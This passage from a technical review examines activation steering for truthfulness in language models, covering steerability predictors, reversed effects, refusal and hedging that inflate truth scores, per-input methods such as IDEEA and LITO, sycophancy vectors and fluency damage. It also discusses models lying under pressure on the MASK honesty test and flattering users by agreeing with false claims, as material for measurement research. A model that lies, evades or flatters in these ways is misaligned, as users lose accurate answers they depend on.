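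$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(p^+) - \text{mean}(p^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(p^+) + \text{var}(p^-)\right)}}$$

If the two class means are +1 and −1 and each class is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, then $d'$ is 4 and about 2% of activations lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, $d'$ is 1 and about 31% do.

Braun and colleagues found that across the 36 datasets, higher agreement and higher $d'$ both went with larger steering effects and fewer reversals. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested the same idea on six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It used 38 datasets, including five on truthfulness that Ying and colleagues assembled, and compared every combination of dataset and layer. Directional agreement correlated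 with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82, depending on the model, and so accounted for roughly 40% to 67% of the variation. The paper's signal-to-noise ratio, which divides the squared length of the vector by the total variance within the two classes, correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.69 to 0.82. These figures pool the truthfulness datasets with 26 persona and seven safety datasets, so they don't show how well the measures work for truthfulness alone.

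Bhattarai and Alhanai also built artificial activations from a known direction plus random interference. Directional agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the difference of means matched the known direction. This suggests that agreement is high when the difference of means recovers the right direction, provided that one exists, as it always did in the artificial data.

High agreement doesn't guarantee good steering. In Braun's thesis, prompts with instructions or worked examples gave much more consistent differences than prompts with only a filled-in letter. Without the letter, the vector from ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from the full sample on most datasets. Yet these vectors steered no better, possibly because every pair contained the same instructions. Every difference would then share a component that came from the instructions, whether or not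 that component had much to do with the model's choice of answer.

### Which dataset, and which question

Each measurement gives one number for a dataset at a given layer. A developer can use them to tell that a vector is likely to be unreliable, but not to identify the questions on which it will reverse. Other predictors have the same limit. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) uses alignment, measured before any steering, to find promising layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) predicts which concepts and layers can be steered, on simple completions such as naming a country's continent.

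Braun's thesis compares vectors built from the seven kinds of prompt. Their results were strongly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8, but the correlations across individual questions were much more mixed. At that level, the vectors from worked examples alone correlated negatively with many of the others. A question that one vector moves the wrong way may therefore respond well to another vector for the same behaviour, so calling the question itself "anti-steerable" is a simplification. This also limits the thesis's conclusion about the source of unreliability. The model's representation of a behaviour may determine roughly how many questions reverse, but the choice of vector strongly affects which ones.

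A direct test would be to record the activation for each test question with each of its two answers, then compute the cosine between the difference in activations and the steering vector. If opposing examples cause reversals, the questions with negative cosines should be the ones that reverse, as they are in the first invented example. The test requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it could explain reversals but couldn't be used to warn users about them.

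### What a constant push cannot do

The thesis treats steering as a search for a function that turns an activation for the unwanted behaviour into one for the wanted behaviour and leaves everything else unchanged. With a steering vector, that function can only move every activation by the same amount in the same direction. This works well only if the differences between the paired activations point in similar directions and have similar lengths, since every activation gets the same strength.

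The second condition held, since the lengths of the differences had a similar bell-shaped distribution in every dataset, whether or not it was easy to steer. The first condition often failed. The thesis measured this failure by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of their mean. This ratio is 1 if all the differences point the same way and grows as they cancel out. It was around 2 for the most steerable datasets and above 4 for the least steerable.

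A shortage of examples doesn't explain this, because 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector on most datasets. The thesis concludes that a single direction approximates some behaviours poorly, and that these probably need a more flexible intervention, such as one that chooses a direction for each input. But it tested only constant vectors. It also describes its evidence as correlational, so agreement and steerability could both be caused by something else.

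A ratio of 4 also has more than one possible cause. It would arise if 62.5% of the differences pointed one way and 37.5% the opposite way, or if all of them leaned slightly towards the vector and scattered widely to the sides. In the least steerable datasets, the differences were widely dispersed, and some were at right angles to the vector, which fits the second case at least as well as the first. In the second case, the vector moves every activation in the right direction, so any shift towards the wrong answer must arise after layer 13.

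### How the later layers respond

More than half of Llama 2 7B lies between layer 13 and the output. If those later layers were linear, adding a vector at layer 13 would change the scores of the letters A and B by the same amounts on every input. The shift in the logit difference would be some number $c$ whenever the target answer was under A, and $-c$ whenever it was under B. Any other variation between inputs has to come from the later layers, where the vector's effect depends on the rest of the activation, so the geometry of the examples can't be the whole explanation.

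For a small strength $\lambda$, the change in the logit difference on input $x$ is approximately

$$\Delta m(x) \approx \lambda\, g_x \cdot v + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\, v^\top H_x\, v$$

where $g_x$ is the direction in activation space that raises the logit difference fastest on that input, and $H_x$ describes how the response bends. Either term can cause a reversal. If $v$ points against $g_x$, the first term is negative, and a negative strength would help. If the second term is negative and large, the push may work at a low strength and fail at a higher one. For example, with $g_x \cdot v = 1$ and $v^\top H_x v = -3$, the change is about +0.13 at strength 0.5, −0.5 at strength 1 and −2.5 at strength −1.

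Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, attribute much of the unreliability to this bending. They estimated the "sharp directions", along which the model's response to a vector curves most, averaged over 12 prompts. They then subtracted the steering vector's components along the 15 sharpest. These components accounted for only 1% to 5% of the vector's squared length, so the cleaned vector was within about 13 degrees of the original.

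The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The original vector was meant to raise the refusal rate on harmful requests, but it lowered Qwen's from 78% to between 36% and 44%, while the cleaned vector raised it to between 88% and 98%. The cleaned vector did better than the original in all 25 comparisons on written answers, across sentiment, sycophancy and refusal.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the vector and kept the examples fixed. In four refusal cases, they also tried reversing the sign of a vector that pushed the wrong way. This did worse than cleaning the vector every time, by 23 to 38 percentage points, which is hard to explain if the vector was only pointing backwards.

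Some of the paper's other claims are weaker. It reports that the sharp part alone "reverses" behaviour on 53% to 100% of inputs, but its measure counts an input as reversed whenever the steered model prefers the wrong first token, even if the model already preferred that token before steering. Random vectors scored 60% to 86% on the same measure in most conditions, so these rates are not comparable with those of Tan and colleagues or Braun. Each steering vector also came from only 20 pairs, whereas in Braun's thesis vectors from prompts with a filled-in letter often needed about 100 pairs to stabilise. Small samples may therefore partly explain the vectors with the wrong sign.

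The sycophancy task is the closest to truthfulness, since it measures whether the model honestly disagrees with a misconception. The original vector reduced honesty on this task, and the cleaned vector reduced it less. Azizi and colleagues don't describe the cleaned vector's result as a gain over the unsteered model.

Billa's results point to another way the later layers matter. He applied a model's output step to its intermediate activations to see whether the right answer was already the top prediction. Concepts could be steered better when this was true for a larger share of prompts, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across 24 concepts and five models. A trained probe could classify the answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect, so here too a property was easier to detect than to steer.

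### Three simpler explanations

The model may already show the behaviour, which leaves little for steering to add. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found that the response to a refusal vector follows an S-shaped curve as strength increases, so it flattens out, or saturates, at the extremes. Billa uses saturation to explain why a gender vector raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012, but the starting probability was about 0.4, which seems to leave plenty of room. Saturation can explain why a vector has no effect on some inputs, and small random shifts could then make about half of those inputs count as reversals. It can't explain large shifts in the wrong direction, because an S-shaped curve flattens without turning down.

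The examples may also be poor. The model could have a good direction for the behaviour, while the questions used to find it also differ in length, tone or topic. Braun's results make a shortage of examples an unlikely cause, and rewording the prompts didn't help, but nobody in that study tried different questions.

Finally, one label may cover several behaviours. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that the preferred steering direction varied across regions of a model's activation space, and that vectors computed for clusters within a dataset lay far from the vector for the whole dataset. The label "truthful" could easily cover such clusters. On TruthfulQA, a model can avoid a falsehood by recalling an obscure fact, rejecting the premise of a question or admitting that it doesn't know. If these behaviours rely on different directions, the average of those directions will help on some questions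 and hurt on others, much as in the first invented example.

### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations make different predictions about the inputs that reverse:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| The label covers several behaviours | Reversed inputs fall into recognisable groups, and a vector built from one group works reliably within it |
| The later layers bend the response | Reversals disappear at low strengths, and a negative strength often harms the same inputs too |
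| The model already shows the behaviour | Reversed shifts are small and occur mostly where the unsteered logit difference is already high |
| The examples are poor | New questions about the same behaviour give a vector that reverses fewer inputs |
| No fixed direction fits the behaviour | Neither new questions nor separate vectors for subgroups help much |

Some of these tests need only existing data. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on each question, including those from TruthfulQA. Fitting a curve to each question's measurements, instead of a straight line, would show whether a reversal was present from the smallest strength or began only at a higher one. The same data include the unsteered logit difference, which is needed to test the saturation explanation. Testing whether the questions involve several behaviours would take a little more work. One could group the TruthfulQA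 questions by category or by the kind of answer they require, build a vector for each group, and try it on the other groups.

Some causes of reversal are compatible with a single honesty mechanism. A model could have one and still respond badly to a crude intervention or a vector built from poor examples. Reversals would count against a single mechanism if they depended on the type of question, persisted with vectors built from better examples, and appeared even at very low steering strengths. The results so far don't show this for truthfulness. Braun's 36 datasets don't cover it, and Bhattarai and Alhanai's study includes five truthfulness datasets but averages results over whole datasets, which hides reversals on individual questions.

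## Truth scores raised by refusing, hedging or disagreeing

A steering vector can raise a model's truth score without making the model report more of what it knows. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a true answer, so a vector that makes a model decline more questions raises the truth rate even if the model answers no more questions correctly. Hedging can also help a model avoid false assertions, and a model that disagrees more readily will do well on any test that consists mostly of false statements.

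### A hundred questions before and after steering

Suppose a researcher puts the same 100 questions to a model with and without a truthfulness vector. The numbers are invented.

| | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| True and informative answers | 50 | 40 |
| "No comment" | 20 | 45 |
| False answers | 30 | 15 |
| Truth rate | 70% | 85% |
| Informativeness rate | 80% | 55% |

The truth rate rises by 15 points, but the user gets 10 fewer useful true answers. The simplest explanation is that the model declined to answer 25 more questions, of which it had previously answered 10 correctly and 15 falsely.

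That trade is worthwhile if a false answer does more than two-thirds as much harm as a correct one does good. The model was right on 62.5% of the questions it answered before steering and on 73% afterwards. Refusing 25 of the originally answered questions at random would have removed about 16 correct answers and 9 false ones, so the steered model's refusals removed more false answers than random refusals would have. But the vector changed when the model answers, without making it answer any additional question correctly.

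The usual safeguard is to multiply the truth rate by the informativeness rate. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are true and informative, $r$ the share of refusals and $f$ the share of false answers. If every answer falls into one of these groups, then

$$T \times I = (a + r)(a + f) = a + rf$$

because $a + r + f = 1$. The product therefore overstates the share of useful true answers by $rf$. In the example it falls from 56% to 47%, so it catches the problem. It would miss a milder case. If the counts went from 50 useful, 5 refused and 45 false to 48, 30 and 22, the product would rise from 52% to 55% although the model gave fewer useful true answers.

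### The trade-off in the first ITI experiments

Li and colleagues (2023) found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness. As they increased the steering strength, LLaMA-7B became more truthful but answered "I have no comment" more often, and the product of its truthfulness and informativeness rates rose and then fell. They had no theory for choosing the best strength and left the choice to users, who might prefer a high strength if they mainly want to avoid false answers and a lower one if they also want helpful answers.

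The loss of informativeness differed between models. Steering raised the truth rate of Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA, from 55.6% to 88.6%, but the product of truth rate and informativeness rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%. Dividing the product by the truth rate gives an informativeness of about 93% before steering and 84% after it. The informativeness of Alpaca, fine-tuned from the same base model, stayed above 97%.

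Methods other than steering can also increase refusals. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on true answers, the truth rate rose from 31.6% to 47.1%, but the product of the truth and informativeness rates rose only from 30.5% to 36.1%. This implies that informativeness fell from about 97% to 77%. Putting example questions and answers in the prompt gave 49.5% for both the truth rate and the product, with no loss of informativeness. A blind human check found that the automated judge slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

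Part of the cause may lie in the data. For some TruthfulQA questions the reference answer is itself "I have no comment", so the examples of true answers include refusals. If a share $q$ of the true examples decline to answer, the difference of means becomes

$$v = (1-q)\,(m_{\text{assert}} - m_{\text{false}}) + q\,(m_{\text{decline}} - m_{\text{false}})$$

where each $m$ is the average activation of one kind of answer. The second term pushes the model towards declining. Rebuilding the vector without those examples would show how much of the effect comes from them.

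### IDEEA, a direction for each input

Wang and colleagues argue that the fault lies in using one direction for every input. Their method, IDEEA, works on the same attention-head outputs as ITI but replaces the single direction with a small set:

1. For each head, split the activations from true answers into between two and six clusters, and do the same for the false answers, with the same number of clusters.
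2. Pair each false cluster with one true cluster, choosing the pairing whose directions, from false centre to true centre, resemble each other most.
3. While the model writes, pick one of these directions according to the current activation, and add it.

Suppose each activation had two numbers, with true answers clustered around (4, 0) and (0, 4) and false answers around (1, 0) and (0, 1). The ordinary difference of means is (1.5, 1.5). Adding it to a false answer at (1, 0) gives (2.5, 1.5), which lies between the two true clusters. IDEEA pairs (1, 0) with (4, 0) and adds (3, 0), which moves the answer into the true cluster around (4, 0).

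The method has two versions. "Min-perp" picks the direction with the smallest component perpendicular to the current activation, so that steering changes the activation's own direction as little as possible. "Nearest-cluster" finds the closest cluster centre and uses that cluster's direction.

Wang and colleagues compared IDEEA with ITI, CAA and two other methods that treat every input alike. Spectral Editing of Activations (SEA) replaces the activation with projections that keep what correlates with true examples and remove what correlates with false ones, instead of adding a vector. The other method adds a truth-related feature from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler components. Wang and colleagues used half of the TruthfulQA questions to build the interventions and the other half to evaluate them. Within the second half, they chose the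 settings on four-fifths of the questions and scored the methods on the remaining fifth, rotating through five splits.

Although the paper calls its main score a product of two rates, the reported values match the share of answers that are both true and informative. For unsteered Llama 2 7B, 93.7% times 63.0% would be 59.0%, but the paper gives 56.7%. That makes the score the stricter of the two measures. Here are the results in percent, with the min-perp version standing for IDEEA:

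| Model | Truth rate, unsteered | Truth rate, ITI | Both, unsteered | Both, ITI | Both, CAA | Both, SEA | Both, IDEEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.7 | 95.7 | 56.7 | 50.9 | 75.7 | 87.3 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.3 | 88.4 | 70.6 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 79.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 81.8 | 86.8 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 79.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 89.1 | 94.9 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 72.7 | 81.5 |
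| Gemma 2 9B | 85.3 | 86.1 | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 88.6 | 90.4 | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.4 | 27.1 | 57.2 |

ITI raised the truth rate on all six models, but a higher truth rate didn't always come with more useful true answers. On Llama 3 8B, the truth rate rose by almost six points while the share of useful true answers fell by one point. On Llama 2 7B, informativeness fell from 63.0% to 54.9%, and steering led to about two fewer false answers and six fewer useful true ones per 100. The share of useful true answers varied by several points between the five splits, so the drop on Llama 2 7B may partly be noise.

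On Gemma 2 9B, ITI barely changed the truth rate but raised informativeness from 73.2% to 90.9%, so the "truthfulness" vector mainly made the model answer questions it had previously declined. The method made one model's answers less informative and another's far more informative, while the truth rate rose in both.

Min-perp improved the useful share on every model, by 34.2% on average relative to the unsteered score, against 17.4% for SEA, 16.2% for ITI and 10.8% for CAA. The nearest-cluster version gained 28.5%. The sparse-autoencoder feature lowered the score on the three models that had one. But the averages are dominated by Gemma 2 2B, where the score doubled from a very low base. Without it, the mean gain is about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA, so the evidence that IDEEA beats the best fixed method depends heavily on that one small model. ITI's gain may also be understated, since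 on three of the six models it did best at the highest strength that Wang and colleagues tried.

The method was tested on other behaviours with Llama 3 8B. It was the most successful method at turning left-leaning opinions into right-leaning ones, and it came second to the sparse-autoencoder feature at making replies to toxic prompts safe. In an economic game about sharing money, the nearest-cluster version scored highest among the steering methods, though a system prompt that only named the desired personality did nearly as well.

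### Refusals and other uninformative answers

Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's poor result on Llama 2 7B to a collapse into refusal. They write that refusals climb to 31% of all answers under ITI, but their breakdown shows that refusals fell, from 36.5% for the unsteered model to 30.6% with ITI. The wider group of uninformative answers did grow, from 37.0% to 45.1%.

Before steering, almost every uninformative answer was a refusal. Under ITI, 14.5% of all answers were uninformative but didn't count as refusals. The shift was similar on Llama 3 8B, where refusals dropped from 18.7% to 0.3% while uninformative answers rose from 20.8% to 27.6%. Refusals also fell on Qwen2.5 7B, from 13.4% to 10.1%, and rose only on Mistral 7B, from 4.1% to 5.6%. These results therefore don't support the claim that ITI generally makes models refuse more.

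The new uninformative answers could be vague, off-topic or broken, or they could be refusals in unusual words. Wang and colleagues refer to "refusal patterns", which suggests that they searched for set phrases, and such searches miss many refusals. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) checked a phrase-based refusal counter against an independent judge on 160 steered and unsteered replies. Of the replies the counter flagged, 97.9% were refusals, but it found only 57.5% of the refusals that the judge found, because it overlooked replies that declined without a phrase such as "I cannot". Agreement with the judge fell to 50% at the highest steering strength. A drop in counted refusals can therefore mean that steering has changed their wording.

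### Whether true answers form clusters

Wang and colleagues take IDEEA's success as evidence that activations for true answers occupy several distinct regions. They speculate that the regions may correspond to confident assertions, careful hedges and refusals, and that a single direction pushes a model into whichever region is easiest to reach.

The evidence for separate regions is weak. K-means, the clustering procedure they used, returns as many clusters as the user asks for, even when the points form a single round cloud. They chose the number of clusters by the score on TruthfulQA. On Gemma 2 9B, the min-perp version did best with six clusters and the nearest-cluster version with two. If the regions were a real feature of the model, both versions should have done best with about the same number.

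The plots that show several regions come from selected attention heads. For each model, Wang and colleagues plotted the three heads where IDEEA's shifted activations matched the true ones better than ITI's by the widest margin. These heads illustrate the idea but provide little evidence about the other heads. The regions appeared under all four methods of reducing the data to two dimensions, though some of these methods can create gaps that the original space lacks.

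Letting each input choose freely among all pairs of clusters lowered the score on all six models, by an average of 3.3 points compared with nearest-cluster. Also letting a standard measure of cluster quality set the number of clusters for each head lowered it by a further 4.1 points. Making the direction depend on the input helped, but the version that followed the apparent structure of the data most closely did worst.

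Reducing refusals doesn't require several directions. CAA uses one vector for every input, and it cut refusals on Llama 2 7B from 36.5% to 15.4%. SEA, which also applies the same edit to every input, cut them to 7.6%, slightly below min-perp's 8.1%. A person could easily check whether the clusters correspond to assertions, hedges and refusals by reading and labeling the example answers in them. Until someone does that, the results show that several directions can work better than one on the same heads, but they fall well short of showing that the model has several kinds of truthfulness.

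### Choosing the strength for each question

Another response to unwanted refusals is to keep the steering direction and vary its strength. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat with ITI at rising strengths and found that some questions got a correct answer only at a low strength and others only at a high one. None of the strengths they tried produced a correct answer to the question of which flag is red with a gold star.

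LITO generates one answer at each of five steering strengths. A small network reads the model's last-layer activations for all five answers, in order of strength, and estimates whether each answer is correct. Among the answers the network accepts, LITO returns the one to which the model gave the highest probability. If the network accepts none, LITO returns "I have no comment". These refusals are intended, and the training aims to produce them on questions where steering does not yield a correct answer.

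LITO scored higher than ITI in 18 of 20 comparisons, across four sets of questions and five models from GPT-2 to Llama-2-13B-Chat. ITI ran at its best single strength, chosen with hindsight. With Llama-2-7B-Chat on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, the score was 29.2 unsteered, 31.7 with ITI and 38.8 with LITO. On TruthfulQA the same model scored 45.1, 49.9 and 49.6, so a fixed strength did just as well there.

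The score itself rewards refusals, however. It is the geometric mean of accuracy and of "truthfulness", where truthfulness includes every "I have no comment":

$$TA = \sqrt{(a + r)\,a}$$

Suppose steering takes a model from 50 correct, 20 refused and 30 false answers to 45 correct, 45 refused and 10 false. The TA score rises from 59 to 64 although the model gets five fewer questions right. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge that LITO gives up some accuracy for truthfulness, but report that its accuracy stayed within 5% of ITI's in 16 of 20 cases. LITO must generate five full answers to every question. A simpler rule, which takes the most probable of the five and refuses if its probability is below a threshold, slightly beat LITO with Vicuna-7B on two sets of questions, so part of the gain comes from being able to decline.

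*Steering When Necessary* (2025) argues that ITI can spoil correct answers because it steers every answer equally strongly. Its own method sets the strength during generation and doesn't intervene where the answer is already correct. The paper also explains that selective steering is harder for truthfulness than for refusal of harmful requests, because a harmful request is recognisable from the prompt, while it is rarely clear from a question whether the model is about to answer it wrongly.

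Later methods that adapt the steering have also kept informativeness high. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) used a controller from engineering to raise the product score of Llama-3-8B by about 17% while keeping informativeness above 96%. A constant vector raised the score by about 13%, but informativeness fell noticeably. The product scores are similar even though the controller improved the model's answers while the constant vector partly made it answer less. *WAQS* (2026) also reports higher product scores for an activation-dependent shift than for constant vectors. These results don't show that any of the methods avoids refusals for the reason its designers give.

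### Hedging

Hedging is harder to detect than refusing. An answer such as "some people believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" asserts nothing false and tells the reader something relevant. A truth judge and an informativeness judge could both accept it, though it doesn't correct the misconception. Multiplying the truth rate by the informativeness rate doesn't solve this problem, so researchers have to count hedges separately.

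Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, used a steering vector to change how much doubt Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B express. They define verbal uncertainty as one minus the probability that a listener would give to the claim after hearing the answer, and had a larger language model score it. "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth". For each model, they took the average activation on the questions it answered with the most expressed doubt and subtracted the average on those it answered with the least. Adding the resulting vector made all three models express more doubt, and subtracting it made them express less. A vector from one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets.

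They also measured how uncertain the model was underneath, by sampling several answers and checking how much their meanings differed. The two kinds of uncertainty matched poorly. In Llama their correlation was 0.59 on one set of questions and 0.05 on another, so a model may sound sure while its answers change from one attempt to the next. Ji and colleagues used the vector to bring the tone closer to the underlying uncertainty. Averaged over three sets of questions, in percent:

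| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Mistral 7B, before | Mistral 7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.5 | 46.4 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Refused | 19.1 | 27.9 | 7.8 | 21.2 |
| Wrong and confident | 32.4 | 22.3 | 46.9 | 29.1 |
| Wrong but hedged | – | 3.4 | – | 6.3 |

Confident errors fell by nearly a third in Llama, while refusals rose by 8.8 points and hedged errors by 3.4. On one set of questions, Mistral's refusals rose from 15.4% to 43.6%. The headline result, a 30% cut in confident hallucinations, therefore came mostly from models declining to answer rather than hedging. Correct answers fell by only about two points in each model. ITI had a much worse trade-off on Llama 2 7B, though the questions and judges differ.

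Hedging and refusing are distinct in text. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) classified the refusals of 16 models and found no hedging in them. But the vector that Ji and colleagues built raised both, which makes sense because their scale of expressed doubt runs from a plain answer to "I don't know". A truthfulness vector that overlaps with this one would change a model's hedging and refusals together. Measuring the angle between the two vectors in the same model would be an easy first check for overlap.

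More hedging makes a model more honest only if it hedges wrong answers more often than right ones. In unsteered models, hedging is only weakly related to error. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged answers 40% of the time. Hedged wording scored 0.56 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. A steering vector that added hedges to all answers alike would weaken this signal further.

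### Evasion in tests of honesty

MASK has a similar loophole because it doesn't count evasive replies as lies, so the gain that Herbster and colleagues reported on it may come partly from evasion. If they used the benchmark's own formula, their best method cut lies from 46.4% of cases to 18.8%, but we can't tell from the score how many of the lies were replaced by true statements and how many by evasions. The gains were largest where the model knew the facts or the prompt supplied them, and smaller where the model was pressured to make up statistics.

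*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* seems to score honesty more strictly than the original MASK study, probably counting only replies that agreed with the model's belief as honest. If so, evasion cannot explain why steering across many layers raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B from 20.8% to 38.0%. The unsteered score is well below the 37% scored by the model that lied most in the MASK study, even though smaller models tended to lie less in that study. Steering at one layer, a simpler method, lowered the scores of two Qwen models, from 27.0% to 24.4% and from 23.4% to 20.9%.

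### Disagreeing with false and true claims alike

Researchers usually test a vector meant to reduce sycophancy by giving the model a user's opinion and checking whether the vector makes it agree less often. A vector that just made the model say "no" would pass this test. Buchan (2026) instead tested both sides of each topic in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*. For example, in one conversation the user thinks the Earth is flat, and in another the user thinks it is round.

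Buchan wrote opposing statements on 25 topics, from pets and seasons to vaccines and the Moon landing, and asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct for its view of each statement 20 times, as "a friend having a casual conversation". On seven topics, nearly all matters of taste, the model agreed with both sides most of the time. For example, it agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. On the six topics with a settled scientific answer, it almost never agreed with the false statement. The model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films but only 16% of the time with the reverse, which shows a preference for books. Testing only the first statement could have made that preference look like flattery.

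The steering vector was the average layer 8 activation before disagreeing replies minus the average before agreeing ones. At strength 2, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell by 89% from a baseline of 93%. Agreement with correct factual statements also fell, by 20% over all six topics and by 14% over the five on which the model had mostly agreed before steering. The model became less likely to confirm that the Earth is round and that vaccines do not cause autism. Agreement with the false versions was already near zero and stayed there, so a test with only the false versions would have found no harm.

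The vector therefore pushed towards disagreement in general, though it reduced some kinds of agreement much more than others. The more readily the unsteered model agreed with both sides of a topic, the more steering reduced its agreement, with a correlation of 0.88 on the original topics and 0.84 on 12 new ones. A random vector produced almost none of the gap between the sycophantic and factual topics, so the gap is not a general effect of disturbing the model.

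The two kinds of agreement did look different inside the model. Buchan found the main directions along which activations varied before sycophantic agreement and, separately, before factual agreement. The two sets of directions overlapped only half as much as sets from random splits of the same data. But the steering vector lay about equally within both sets, so it could not act on one kind of agreement without affecting the other. As with truth probes, detecting a difference in the activations does not mean a simple vector can use it.

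The results also depended on the prompt's wording. When a neutral prompt replaced the casual one, sycophantic agreement dropped to 5% without any steering. The vector, at half the earlier strength, then cut agreement with correct facts from 100% to 70%, compared with 100% to 97% under the casual prompt. Under a third prompt, which asked for an expert's honest assessment, sycophantic agreement was even lower, at 2%, but the vector cut agreement with correct facts only from 100% to 93%. That comparison used three factual topics with ten replies each.

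This result comes from one small model and may not carry over to others. On Mistral-7B, the same kind of vector reduced sycophantic agreement only from 96% to 85%, too little for a useful test of side effects. Buchan also leaves open whether steering individual attention heads, as ITI does, would separate the two kinds of agreement.

The same doubt applies to TruthfulQA, because its questions target misconceptions and "no" is often the right reply. In Buchan's tests, the unsteered model never agreed that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, but it agreed with the correct statement, that knuckle-cracking does not cause arthritis, only 45% of the time. A test of misconceptions alone would give that model a perfect score. Buchan proposes paired tests for deception and hallucination too. For a truthfulness vector, that would mean asking the model about each misconception and its correction,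 and crediting the vector only if it improves answers about the misconception without worsening answers about the correction.

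## Losses of fluency, knowledge and unrelated behaviour

A steering vector can make a model's text repetitive or incoherent, lower its scores on knowledge tests, and change behaviour unrelated to truthfulness, such as which political opinions it agrees with. These unintended changes are off-target effects. Most of the evidence comes from steering models with 2 to 9 billion parameters towards traits and topics other than truthfulness.

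### Why stronger steering breaks the text

Most current models rescale an activation to a standard size before each attention step and each multilayer perceptron reads it. A steering vector therefore competes with the rest of the activation for a fixed amount of room. Suppose the original activation has length 1 and the vector, at right angles to it, has length $r$. After rescaling, the original content shrinks to

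$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+r^2}}$$

of its former size. That is 89% for a vector half as long as the activation, 71% for one of equal length and 24% for one four times as long. The original content includes what the model has worked out about the question, the grammar of the sentence and the words it has already written, and later layers receive all of it more faintly as the strength rises. Those layers also never met such activations in training, so there is no reason to expect a sensible response.

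The softmax at the end makes matters worse. Suppose steering raises the logit of one word by $c$ at every position, and that the word has a probability $p$ without steering. Its new probability is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{c}}{1 - p + p\,e^{c}}$$

A word's probability rises from 1% to 17% at $c = 3$ and 80% at $c = 6$. If the logit rises in proportion to the steering strength, doubling the strength turns a noticeable habit into a reply that consists mostly of one word. Each generated word is also fed back to the model, so each repetition becomes part of the context for the next word. A constant vector keeps pushing after the answer has reached the intended state.

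### Measuring the damage

The usual way to detect broken text is to have a second language model score each reply. *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, an evaluation suite published in October 2026 by Yang, Jiang and colleagues, uses judges from AxBench, an earlier steering benchmark, to rate fluency and relevance as 0, 1 or 2. For AxBench, five people each rated 30 steered texts. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and at 0.58 with the judge's. The judge was about as reliable as a person, but people agreed only moderately, so its scores are useful only when averaged over many replies.

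Knowledge tests such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, measure a different loss, and their results depend on how researchers read off the answer. Yang and colleagues compare the probabilities the model gives each candidate answer, so a model that can no longer write a sentence could still do well. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) mostly look for the answer letter in the model's written reply, so a reply without a valid letter counts as a failure.

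A cheaper check compares the probabilities of the next token with and without steering. If $p$ and $q$ are the two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D = \sum_y p(y)\,\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

Siu and colleagues discard any combination of layer and strength whose average divergence on ordinary instructions exceeds 0.1. For example, if the unsteered model gives two tokens a 50% probability each, steering that shifts them to about 71% and 29% produces a divergence of 0.1. The filter covers only the first token of the reply, and an average over prompts can hide a few bad failures.

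Clark builds a limit of this kind into the training of his honesty adapter. He uses the total variation distance, the share of probability that moves from some tokens to others:

$$TV = \frac{1}{2}\sum_y |p(y) - q(y)| \;\le\; 0.3\sqrt{H + 0.1}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the unsteered prediction, which measures how undecided the model is. The limit allows steering to move about 9% of the probability where the model is certain of the next token and about 27% where it is split evenly between two. There is no penalty within the limit, and beyond it the penalty grows steeply. Clark gives the worst tokens the most weight when combining the penalties, because a plain average would hide a few incoherent tokens among many good ones. He prefers this distance to the KL divergence because the KL divergence penalizes large changes to rare tokens only lightly, and these changes can add up.

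A difference-of-means vector has no such safeguard, because the subtraction does not account for fluency. The researcher can limit the damage only by choosing the layer and keeping the strength low.

### Fifty behaviours in one small model

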